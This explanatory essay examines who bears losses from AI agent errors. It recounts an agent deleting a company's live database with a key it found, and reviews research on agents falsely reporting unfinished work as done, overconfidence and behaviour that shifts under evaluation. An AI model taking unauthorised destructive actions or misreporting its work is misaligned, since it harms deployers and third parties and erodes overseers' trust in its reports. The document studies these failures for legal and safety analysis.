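# Who Pays for the Mistakes of AI Agents, and Whether Developers Have Reason to Prevent Them

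## What coding and business agents do, and who can lose when they err

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a company database. Coding agents write and run software. Business agents answer customers, move records between systems and place orders. A chatbot's mistake causes harm only after a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake, often before anyone has read it. The loss may then fall on the business that uses the agent, on the companies that made it, or on people who dealt with neither, depending on contract terms and general law.

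### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, made by the San Francisco company Anysphere, and it was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

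The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes are not supposed to matter. When a login credential did not match, the agent searched for an access key, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and used it to send a single command to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. The command deleted a storage volume that held the live data. The whole thing took nine seconds. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the volume's backups were stored in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

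PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and the agent's own instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, a reply widely reported as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The command itself is better evidence, because it rested on a wrong assumption about what the volume held, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent tested that assumption first. The case is an example of verification failure (acting on a result without an adequate check) and probably also of poor calibration (a mismatch between how confident an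 agent is and how often it is right).

On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them because three months of reservations and new sign-ups were gone. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing his newest customers, but they were missing from the restored database, and he expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

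The data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from the time they made contact. But Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The rental firms were without their recent records for about two days.

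Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the customer has all its data back, that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also describes the restoration as apparently complete. So the lasting loss was a weekend of emergency work for PocketOS and its customers, some disrupted rentals, and any goodwill lost as a result. Crane's post gives no dollar figure. The same actions by the agent would have caused a far larger loss if Railway had not kept copies that PocketOS did not know about.

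Nobody has reported any compensation, though a private settlement is possible. Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel, but coverage in the following days mentions neither a lawsuit nor a payment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS may have had little to claim from Anysphere, Cursor's maker. Under the version of Anysphere's *Terms of Service* online in September 2026, users who turn on automatic code execution accept all of its risks, including data loss, and any claim is capped at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. The April terms may have differed, and a company with a separately negotiated agreement is bound by that agreement instead.

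### Whose agent, and whose key

Press reports got two facts wrong that matter for liability. The first is who makes Cursor. Anysphere does, according to its own terms, and ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported this correctly. Anthropic supplied the underlying model. But *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) says Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib calls it Railway's product. Anysphere later became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, on 14 August 2026, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026).

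The other error is the statement in Smith (2026), *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, that the agent found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Crane and Railway, who disagree about much else, both say it was a Railway key on PocketOS's side. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete storage volumes.

The obvious reply to any claim against a developer is that the customer left a powerful key in a file, and critics on social media said so at the time. ACS quotes Crane's answer, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Crane also blamed Railway, saying that every Railway key carried full powers. Abdelwahab disputes this. He writes that Railway offers keys for a whole account, one workspace or one project, plus a separate system of permissions for outside apps, and that this key was of the broadest kind. He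 concedes that Railway's set-up process made the broad key the easy one to create. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the ordinary keys Abdelwahab lists differ only in how much of an account they reach, and he mentions none that is limited to certain types of action. A narrower key for managing live domains might therefore still have been able to delete a live volume.

Railway is also the company that publicly changed its product. Its dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Within days, Railway added the same delay to the older interface.

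### The chain of parties

Between the training of a model and the person at the rental counter stand several parties, and the law treats them differently.

| Party | What it does | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model | Anthropic |
| Agent vendor | Builds the agent product on the model | Anysphere |
| Hosting company | Runs the systems and stores the data that the agent can reach | Railway |
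| Deployer | Puts the agent to work in its own business | PocketOS |
| User | Gives the agent its task | Crane or a colleague |
| Outsider | Suffers harm without having a contract with the developer | The rental firms and the people renting cars |

"Developer" on its own covers both the model developer and the agent vendor. One firm can also have several of these roles. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists the company as both deployer and harmed party. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That case had no separate vendor, because Anthropic both trains Claude and sells Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes one person who both set the task and lost a year of lecture notes.

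The user of a business agent is often a member of the public. Fortune cites Air Canada's chatbot, which told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. The traveller was the user and the airline was the deployer. The traveller had a contract with the airline but not with whoever built the chatbot. Fortune's article was about a similar mistake at Cursor, where a customer-support bot invented a company policy and some subscribers cancelled. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, was the deployer and lost their business.

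Whether someone counts as an outsider can depend on the developer. PocketOS was Anysphere's customer and appears to have used Claude through Cursor. If it had no agreement of its own with Anthropic, it was an outsider to Anthropic in roughly the same way that the rental firms were outsiders to everyone except PocketOS.

### Contract, tort and externalities

A claim for a loss like this one usually rests on contract or tort. Contract law enforces what the parties promised each other, including any promise to accept less than full compensation. Tort law imposes duties whether or not people have agreed to anything, so a pedestrian can sue a driver.

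Most tort claims of this kind depend on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win a negligence claim, PocketOS would have to show that Anysphere, say, left out a safeguard that a reasonable vendor would have included. In his post, Crane already cites the sort of material a lawyer would look for. Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems, and in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in a restricted mode after an agent had deleted files despite an instruction to stop. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability for products still requires a defect, though, and it is not obvious what counts as a defect in a system that everybody knows will sometimes be wrong.

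Different rules govern the losses of an agent's customer and the losses of outsiders. PocketOS accepted terms when it signed up for Cursor, so its claim against Anysphere starts from those terms. It could also have protected itself, for instance by keeping a backup outside Railway. The rental firms never agreed to Anysphere's terms, so those terms do not ordinarily limit their rights. They had no say in which agent PocketOS used or which keys the agent could find. But they may struggle to recover their losses in tort, because courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

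Smith reports another example of harm to outsiders, which came from the head of a security company that sells protection against this kind of failure. Someone told an agent to create a sample database for testing. The agent found a key, logged into a remote server and copied real records, including personal information, into a database that the whole team could see. The people in those records had probably never heard of the agent. The account doesn't include the firm's name or the date, so it is little more than an illustration.

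The party that first suffers a loss does not always bear it in the end. If a rental firm recovers money from PocketOS under their contract, the loss shifts from an outsider, the rental firm, to the customer, PocketOS, which can then try to recover money from Anysphere or Railway.

Economists call a cost an externality when an activity imposes it on others and whoever carries out the activity doesn't have to take it into account. Suppose a confirmation step would cost an agent vendor $1 million a year and prevent $3 million of losses, $2 million to its customers and $1 million to outsiders. If the vendor pays for none of those losses, building the step leaves it $1 million worse off, even though everyone together would be $2 million better off. But if customers can tell a safer agent from a riskier one and will pay up to $2 million more for the safer one, the vendor has a reason to build the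 step without any lawsuit. If the whole $3 million fell on outsiders, the vendor could not expect even well-informed customers to pay more for the step, so it would lose that reason to build it.

### The argument for shifting liability

People who want developers to pay for more of these losses need a chain of claims to hold. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. These failures are common and costly.
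2. Law and contract leave most of the loss with customers.
3. Developers could prevent much of it more cheaply than anyone else.
4. Customers and competition do not make up for the missing liability.
5. Shifting liability to developers would improve matters by more than it costs.

The first four premises together support the diagnosis that developers have too little reason to fix misplaced confidence and missing checks. Justifying a change in the law also requires the fifth, because liability has drawbacks of its own, such as litigation, higher prices and perhaps customers who take less care with their keys. A reader could also accept some of the premises and reject others. For example, someone could accept that contracts leave PocketOS with nearly all of its loss and still think this right, because PocketOS was the party best placed to keep a second backup. Another reader could agree that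 Anysphere was better placed to prevent the deletion but see no need for new liability, because they expect customers who read about the case to move to a safer product.

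## Calibration failures and verification failures

Researchers have begun to test the first premise, that these failures are common and costly. They have run agents on software repairs, web tasks and business records, compared the agents' reports with the results, and tried several fixes. The findings also bear on the third premise, because some fixes cost cents per task while others are available only to the company that trains the model.

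### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, at every level of confidence. For example, it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so one confident failure, like the PocketOS deletion, cannot establish that an agent is poorly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated agent fails at about one in ten of the tasks it gives a 90% chance of success.

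Researchers commonly use two scores, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, and lower is better on both. To compute the ECE, they group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

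Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It gives five of them a 90% chance of success, and three of those succeed. It gives the other five a 70% chance, and one succeeds.

- ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.20| = 0.40
- Brier score = (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.37

Discrimination is the separate skill of giving likely failures lower confidence than likely successes. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The agent above scores 0.71. The following results keep the same four successes and six failures and change only the stated confidence.

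| Stated chance of success | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Cost to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five tasks, 70% on five | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.71 | $300 |
| The same tasks, corrected to 60% and 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | $225 |
| 40% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | $250 |
| 100% on the successes, 0% on the failures | 0 | 0 | 1 | $150 |

The last column is based on the assumptions that having a person check a task costs $25, a check always catches a failure in time, and an unchecked failure costs $50. Checking then saves money on average whenever the chance of failure is above one half. A deployer who relies on the original figures checks nothing and loses $300 on six failures. With the corrected figures, it checks the five doubtful tasks for $125 and loses $100 on two failures among the rest. An agent that gives every task a 40% chance of success is also perfectly calibrated, but the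 deployer cannot tell which tasks are riskier and pays $250 to check all ten. In this example, the correction saves $75, and a perfect ranking would save another $75.

### Ability, honesty and checking

All four rows describe an agent that completes four tasks in ten, so poor calibration is distinct from lack of ability. But ability still affects measured calibration. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of 0.55 when it succeeds 40% of the time and 0.05 when it succeeds 90% of the time, though it is no better at identifying its own failures. Better models can therefore look better calibrated simply because they fail less.

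Dishonesty is harder to separate because identifying it seems to require a view about what the model "knows". Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoid this problem with a test that doesn't require judging intent. They count an agent as overclaiming when its final response asserts something that evidence already in its working record contradicts, such as having read a file it never opened. An agent that did everything it reported but was too optimistic about the result has not overclaimed.

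A model can make fewer false claims about its work and still become less honest in other ways. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have finished a task, but it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert low-harm claims it knows to be false.

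Reporting a result as done without an adequate check is a verification failure, just as acting on an inadequately checked result is. Both agents and people can fail this way, and it helps to distinguish an agent's failure from a person's. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong place, and the pull request it was supposed to update (a proposal to add code to a shared project) had not changed. The agent failed by reporting "Done" without checking the pull request. The user would have failed separately by accepting the report without checking, but saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and objected. At PocketOS, nobody had the chance to object before the deletion went through.

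### How overconfident agents are

The most direct measurement comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks that typically require changes across several files, and had three models attempt them. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished patch and estimated the chance it was correct. In another version, they told the reviewer to look for bugs first.

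| Model | Predicted success, ordinary review | Actual success | ECE, ordinary → bug-hunting | AUROC, ordinary → bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The ordinary reviewers were badly overconfident, and they ranked patches little better than chance. Asking for confidence estimates earlier did not solve the problem, because Claude's confidence fell during the work on 97% of tasks, successes and failures alike.

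Across the models, bug-hunting reviews reduced the share of failed patches that got a confidence of 70% or more from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave 85% confidence to a plausible one-line fix that failed. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix 25%. A bug-hunting review cost $0.52 a task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

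For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the improvement came only from lowering confidence across the board, by about the same amount on good patches as on bad ones. Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, did better, cutting the model's calibration error to 0.01. Like the correction in the ten-task example, it did not change the order of the tasks. When the ranking is this weak, the corrected figures must lie fairly close to 35% for most patches, so the deployer learns to distrust the agent in general but still does not know which patches to check.

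That difference matters for the argument about incentives because a developer could correct most of the calibration error by publishing an accurate success rate, at almost no cost, but the customer would still have to pay to find the failures. (Whether a known error rate can amount to a legal defect is a separate question.) Bug-hunting did seem to improve the ranking for Gemini and Claude, but with 100 tasks neither gain was statistically significant.

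The experiment is limited because the reviewers could read code but not run tests, which a working agent usually can, and all three models are now well behind the best. But other 2026 papers reach similar conclusions. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks gave an average confidence of 77%, while 31% of the tasks succeeded. Their confidence had dropped to 65% by the end, which was still far too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of asking agents for their confidence and finds that agents are overconfident with all three, though it presents the figures as more promising for ranking.

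A model's internal states may predict its success better than the confidence it states. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict success on shell, database and Python tasks from the numbers that three small open models compute while generating text. For the largest of the three on database tasks, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84, while a predictor based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words reached 0.62, even after correction. Yet the word-probability method had the lower calibration error, 0.018 against 0.055, so someone who looked only at calibration would have picked the less useful tool. The classifier had the better Brier score, which reflects both calibration and the ability to separate successes from failures. The experiment did not include the largest commercial models, so the result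 may not carry over to them.

### How often reported success is false

Software gives an agent a lot of feedback about some mistakes and almost none about others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 scenarios of rising difficulty, set in a fictional company built inside Odoo, a business system that handles orders, stock, purchasing and staff records. The agent scored above 80% on the easy scenarios, but on harder ones it began to break rules it had been given. When told to buy only from American vendors, it wrote code that looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendor's name, although the database had a country field. In another scenario it split up an employee's days off despite a rule that they be consecutive.

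When an agent misspells a field name in code, it gets an error message and can fix the mistake, but an order to the wrong vendor goes through like any other. Ivanov and colleagues found that the agent "almost always reported success", whether the outcome was right or wrong. They give no exact rate, and both models they tested date from 2025, but the lack of an error message does not depend on the model's age. This matters a good deal for business agents, because their worst mistakes tend to be transactions that the system accepts as valid.

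In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Yin, Guan and colleagues had AI agents attempt 519 tasks on copies of consumer websites, once normally and once with a disruption that a competent user could work around, such as a slow response or a misleading "Saved" message. They scored each run by what the site's database contained afterwards. On the disrupted sites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. Four of the six main agents declared at least 99% of their runs finished, so their declarations gave almost no information about whether a run had succeeded.

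The most damaging disruption was a forged success response. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order status. These rates come from sites that the researchers had sabotaged, so they would be too high for ordinary browsing. But people coped much better with the same kinds of disruption. On a subset of 140 tasks, their first-attempt success rate fell by 10 percentage points, compared with an average of 23 points for the six agents on the full set.

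Newer models still misreport their work. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve of them, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, to review sets of files that were well within each model's reading limit. They counted a file as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers chose large, awkward file sets because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these figures too come from demanding conditions.

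The best evidence for everyday work comes from Yang and colleagues, who checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Some of these claims are trivial, like a miscounted to-do list. In a separate set of cases, where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the error, resolving it took a median of under six minutes of agent running time and an average of nearly thirteen. Those figures exclude the user's own time between messages. They also exclude false claims that nobody noticed, which are likely to cause the larger losses. There is therefore good evidence that such errors are common, but the evidence that they are costly still rests mostly on incidents.

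How many of these claims people would catch depends on how much they read, and there is little data on that. Yang and colleagues describe a widespread style of work in which developers state goals in plain language and review the resulting code only minimally, and another in which they hand over a task and come back to a report. Yang and colleagues do not estimate how much code goes unread.

Developers' own figures look better than those from outside tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's summary of Anthropic's June system card, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures may well be right because the tasks differ, which is a reason not to treat any single rate as the model's error rate. *Mythos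 5 Failure Log* (2026), another summary of the June card, describes the model skipping checks that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts during Anthropic's day-to-day use.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's analysis linked such recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic says little about whether this makes the model's behaviour look better or worse in audits than it is in real use.

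### What the fixes cost and who can make them

| Fix | Main cost | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the stated confidence | Records of past outcomes on similar tasks | Model developer, agent vendor or a large deployer |
| Bug-hunting review | $0.29 more per task than an ordinary review | Agent vendor or deployer |
| Re-read the affected system before finishing | A few extra steps per task | Agent vendor; deployers can ask for it in instructions |
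| Compare the report with the agent's log | Another model's pass over the log | Whoever holds the full log, usually the agent vendor |
| Predict failure from internal states | Labelled training runs, then almost nothing per task | Model developer, or anyone running an open model |
| Train for accurate reports | Changes to training and grading | Model developer |
| Human review | Staff time | Deployer |

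The automated checks cost little compared with almost any business loss. Bug-hunting adds $0.29 per task, so it pays for itself if it prevents one $29 loss in a hundred tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (a token is a short piece of text). At those prices, a check that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs $1, while ten minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour costs $15.

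An inexpensive check can still miss many false claims. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for false claims in agents' reports, it found 60% of them. A version of the check that worked through known types of error found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. But checking a report afterwards can't prevent an irreversible action, so a deletion like the one at PocketOS has to be checked before the command runs.

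Customers currently do some of this work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for businesses that build on the model, includes advice on the model's final reports and on wording instructions so that it finishes the whole task. Customers who know about this advice can follow it with little effort, but they cannot change how the model was trained.

The fault may start in training. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders who see only a convincing final report will reward claimed work as readily as finished work, much as some benchmarks reward guessing, though they did not test this. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.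 Nobody can tell how much the training helped without a comparison model that lacked it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that earlier researchers used the Brier score as a training reward only for single answers, and extends the idea to predicting whether a long task will succeed.

Detecting wrong business outcomes also requires somebody to turn the business's rules into tests that fail visibly, as bad code does. Ivanov and colleagues had to define the correct final state of the database before they could see that their agent had failed. In a real company, the deployer or the supplier of its business software knows what the correct result is, and writing the tests takes staff time for each process the agent takes over.

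## Defect and negligence: when a wrong result is the developer's legal fault

To hold a developer liable in tort for an agent's mistake, the claimant has to show that the developer was careless or that the product was defective; the mistake alone is not enough. In practice the two claims overlap a good deal, because both usually require comparing the agent the developer sold with a safer one it could have sold.

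### What a negligence claim requires

A claimant in negligence has to prove four things:

- Duty: the developer owed the claimant reasonable care.
- Breach: the developer failed to take that care.
- Causation: the harm would probably not have happened otherwise.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

For a company like PocketOS, duty is often the hardest of these to establish, because courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss. But breach is the element that separates a wrong result from a legal fault. An agent is not a legal person and cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the carelessness must lie in something people did or failed to do, such as releasing the agent without testing how it handles deletions.

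Scholars disagree about how well this works for systems that choose their own steps. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an AI system's independence shields the people behind it, because it makes it hard to tell what they could have foreseen. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks that agents mostly resemble ordinary products, and that courts already handle similar uncertainty about causes in medical malpractice cases. The deletion cases support Herbosch, at least on foreseeability. Anysphere only had to foresee that an agent with access to live systems would sometimes delete the wrong thing, which the earlier bug in Cursor's restricted mode had already shown. It did not have to foresee the specific command that wiped PocketOS's volume.

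### The Hand formula and a missing confirmation step

The best-known test of breach comes from a case about a sunken barge. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the care a barge owner must take depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it omits a precaution when

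B < P × L

Suppose an agent vendor's customers run 2 million deletion commands a year through its agent. One in 100,000 irreversibly destroys something the customer needed, at an average cost of $50,000, so the expected loss is $0.50 per command. A confirmation prompt would cost the vendor $200,000 a year to build and maintain, or $0.10 per command. It would also take four seconds of the user's time, worth another $0.10 at $90 an hour, which brings the burden to $0.20 per command. If the prompt stopped every mistake, leaving it out would clearly be careless.

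But people approve prompts without reading them, so the proper comparison is between the burden and the loss that the prompt would actually avoid.

| Mistaken deletions that the prompt stops | Loss avoided per command | Careless to omit it, at a burden of $0.20? | Would it probably have stopped a given deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| 45% | $0.225 | Yes, narrowly | No |
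| 30% | $0.15 | No | No |

In the middle row, the vendor was careless but still wins unless the claimant has evidence that this particular user would have read the prompt. The claimant would do better to argue that the vendor should have held each deletion for 48 hours, as Railway's dashboard already did. A hold takes none of the user's time and works even if nobody reads anything. The choice of precaution can decide the case, but the vendor has most of the figures needed to choose well. Courts rarely do the arithmetic this explicitly.

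Hand applied his formula to the party claiming compensation. In January 1944 a row of barges broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted their moorings. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. His absence had not caused the collision, so its owner could recover the collision damage in full. But he could have called for help from nearby tugs with pumps if he had been on board, so the owner recovered only two thirds of the damage from the sinking.

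PocketOS's missing second backup resembles the absent attendant, because a recent copy held elsewhere would not have prevented the deletion but would have spared the company and its customers most of the weekend's work. A court following Hand would reduce compensation only for the long outage, not for the deletion. The broad key that Crane left in a file is different because it helped cause the deletion.

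### Three kinds of defect

American product liability law is stricter for some kinds of defect than for others. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a non-binding 1998 summary of the law that many courts follow, divides defects into three kinds.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, like a crack in one bottle out of a million. The seller is liable no matter how careful it was. Copies of software are normally identical, so this category seems of little use to someone harmed by an agent. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, which would help claimants a great deal because they would not have to propose a better design. But it is hard to say what the developer intended the data to be. If a developer trained an agent exactly as planned, and the plan happened to reward convincing reports over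 accurate ones, the agent does not depart from its intended design.

A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test weighs the cost of the alternative against the risk it would reduce, which is close to the Hand formula, so liability for bad design is less strict than it sounds. Some states, including California, also let claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. For an agent, the alternative design might be a confirmation step, a final check of the affected system, or a review for bugs.

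Failure to warn covers foreseeable risks that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced. Developers already tell customers that AI makes mistakes, so a claimant would need to identify a more specific missing warning, for example that "Done" does not mean the agent has looked at the result. Under the Restatement, a warning does not generally excuse a seller that could reasonably have made the design safer.

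### Product, service or information

This applies only if the agent is a product. Section 19(a) of the Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and also covers other things that people buy and use in a similar enough way. Services are excluded. If customers reach an agent over the internet, pay for it monthly and receive text from it, the agent can look like a service, or like information.

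Courts have been especially reluctant to impose product liability for information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. But the court suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be a product.

Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* says courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, and sees *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as a sign of change. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which she alleged a chatbot had encouraged. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her design-defect claim proceed and, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026),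 rejected the companies' categorical argument against treating software as a product. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

The ruling is a weak precedent. It came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and no other court has to follow it. The case never reached trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed it in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, with 90 days to finalise the deal or seek to reopen the case. The case also concerned a death, while most agent failures result in lost money or data.

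Still, the line between design and ideas is easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. Running a command that deletes a volume is something the software does, while a wrong sales figure in an agent's report looks more like the contents of the mushroom guide. A false "Done" falls in between because it is a statement about the product's own operation. Several bills would remove much of the doubt by classifying AI as a product.

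### An agent that is wrong 3% of the time and always certain

Suppose an agent matches suppliers' invoices to orders. Its vendor discloses that 3% of the matches are wrong, but the agent marks every match "verified". A customer gives it 1,000 invoices a month, and about 30 are matched wrongly, at a cost of $200 each. A person can check an invoice reliably for $10, but checking all of them would cost $10,000 to save $6,000, so the customer sensibly checks none.

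A claim based on the errors alone is weak, because the vendor disclosed them and nobody knows how to build an agent that makes none. The claimant would have to identify a design with a lower error rate that the vendor could reasonably have used at the time.

The customer could instead sue over the agent's false certainty. By the usual measure, the agent is only slightly overconfident. It reports 100% confidence and is right 97% of the time, which is a calibration error of 0.03. If it wrote "97%" beside every invoice, the calibration error would be zero, but the customer would still check none of them. A claim that the agent should have stated its average confidence correctly therefore fails on causation.

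A useful ranking would change what the customer does. If the agent flagged 200 doubtful invoices and they contained 20 of the 30 errors, the customer would spend $2,000 on checks and save $4,000. Mammen and colleagues' classifier ranked database tasks roughly that well. If the flags were little better than chance, the 200 might contain only eight errors, and checking them would lose money. So the claimant's expert would have to show that this vendor could have produced a good ranking for this kind of work, and there is still little published evidence for that.

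The claimant's strongest argument is the missing check. If re-reading the order before marking an invoice "verified" would cost five cents an invoice and catch 20 errors a month, the vendor has omitted a $50 monthly step that would have saved $4,000. The step is specific, cheap and familiar, so it suits both the Hand formula and the design-defect test. The word "verified" is also worse for the vendor than an optimistic forecast would be, because it falsely describes what the agent did.

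The vendor can reasonably reply that its 3% figure already includes the errors a check would have caught, so the customer knew how often the product failed and presumably paid a price to match. This reply may well defeat the customer's claim if the vendor made clear that the figure applied to results marked "verified". It doesn't work against a supplier who never saw the figure and goes unpaid because of a bad match, though the supplier's loss, like the customer's, is purely financial.

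Without the agent's log, the customer could prove the wrong match, the "verified" label and its own loss, but probably not whether the agent had re-read the order or whether the mistake began in the customer's own records. The published error rate would not explain why this particular match was wrong. American courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from an accident that ordinarily happens only when a product is defective. That inference would be weak for an agent that errs 3% of the time when working as designed.

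An American claimant can usually demand an AI agent's log once the case survives a motion to dismiss, if a log was kept. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence it had a duty to preserve, but companies have no general duty to record an agent's steps. A vendor worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore prefer to keep fewer records, even though those records would help it find and fix errors.

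### The European directive

European law deals with several of these problems, mainly for consumers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly makes software a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring an existing agent under the new ones.

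The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts AI systems and cloud software as products, but not information. The difference between a harmful action and a wrong statement therefore matters in Europe too.

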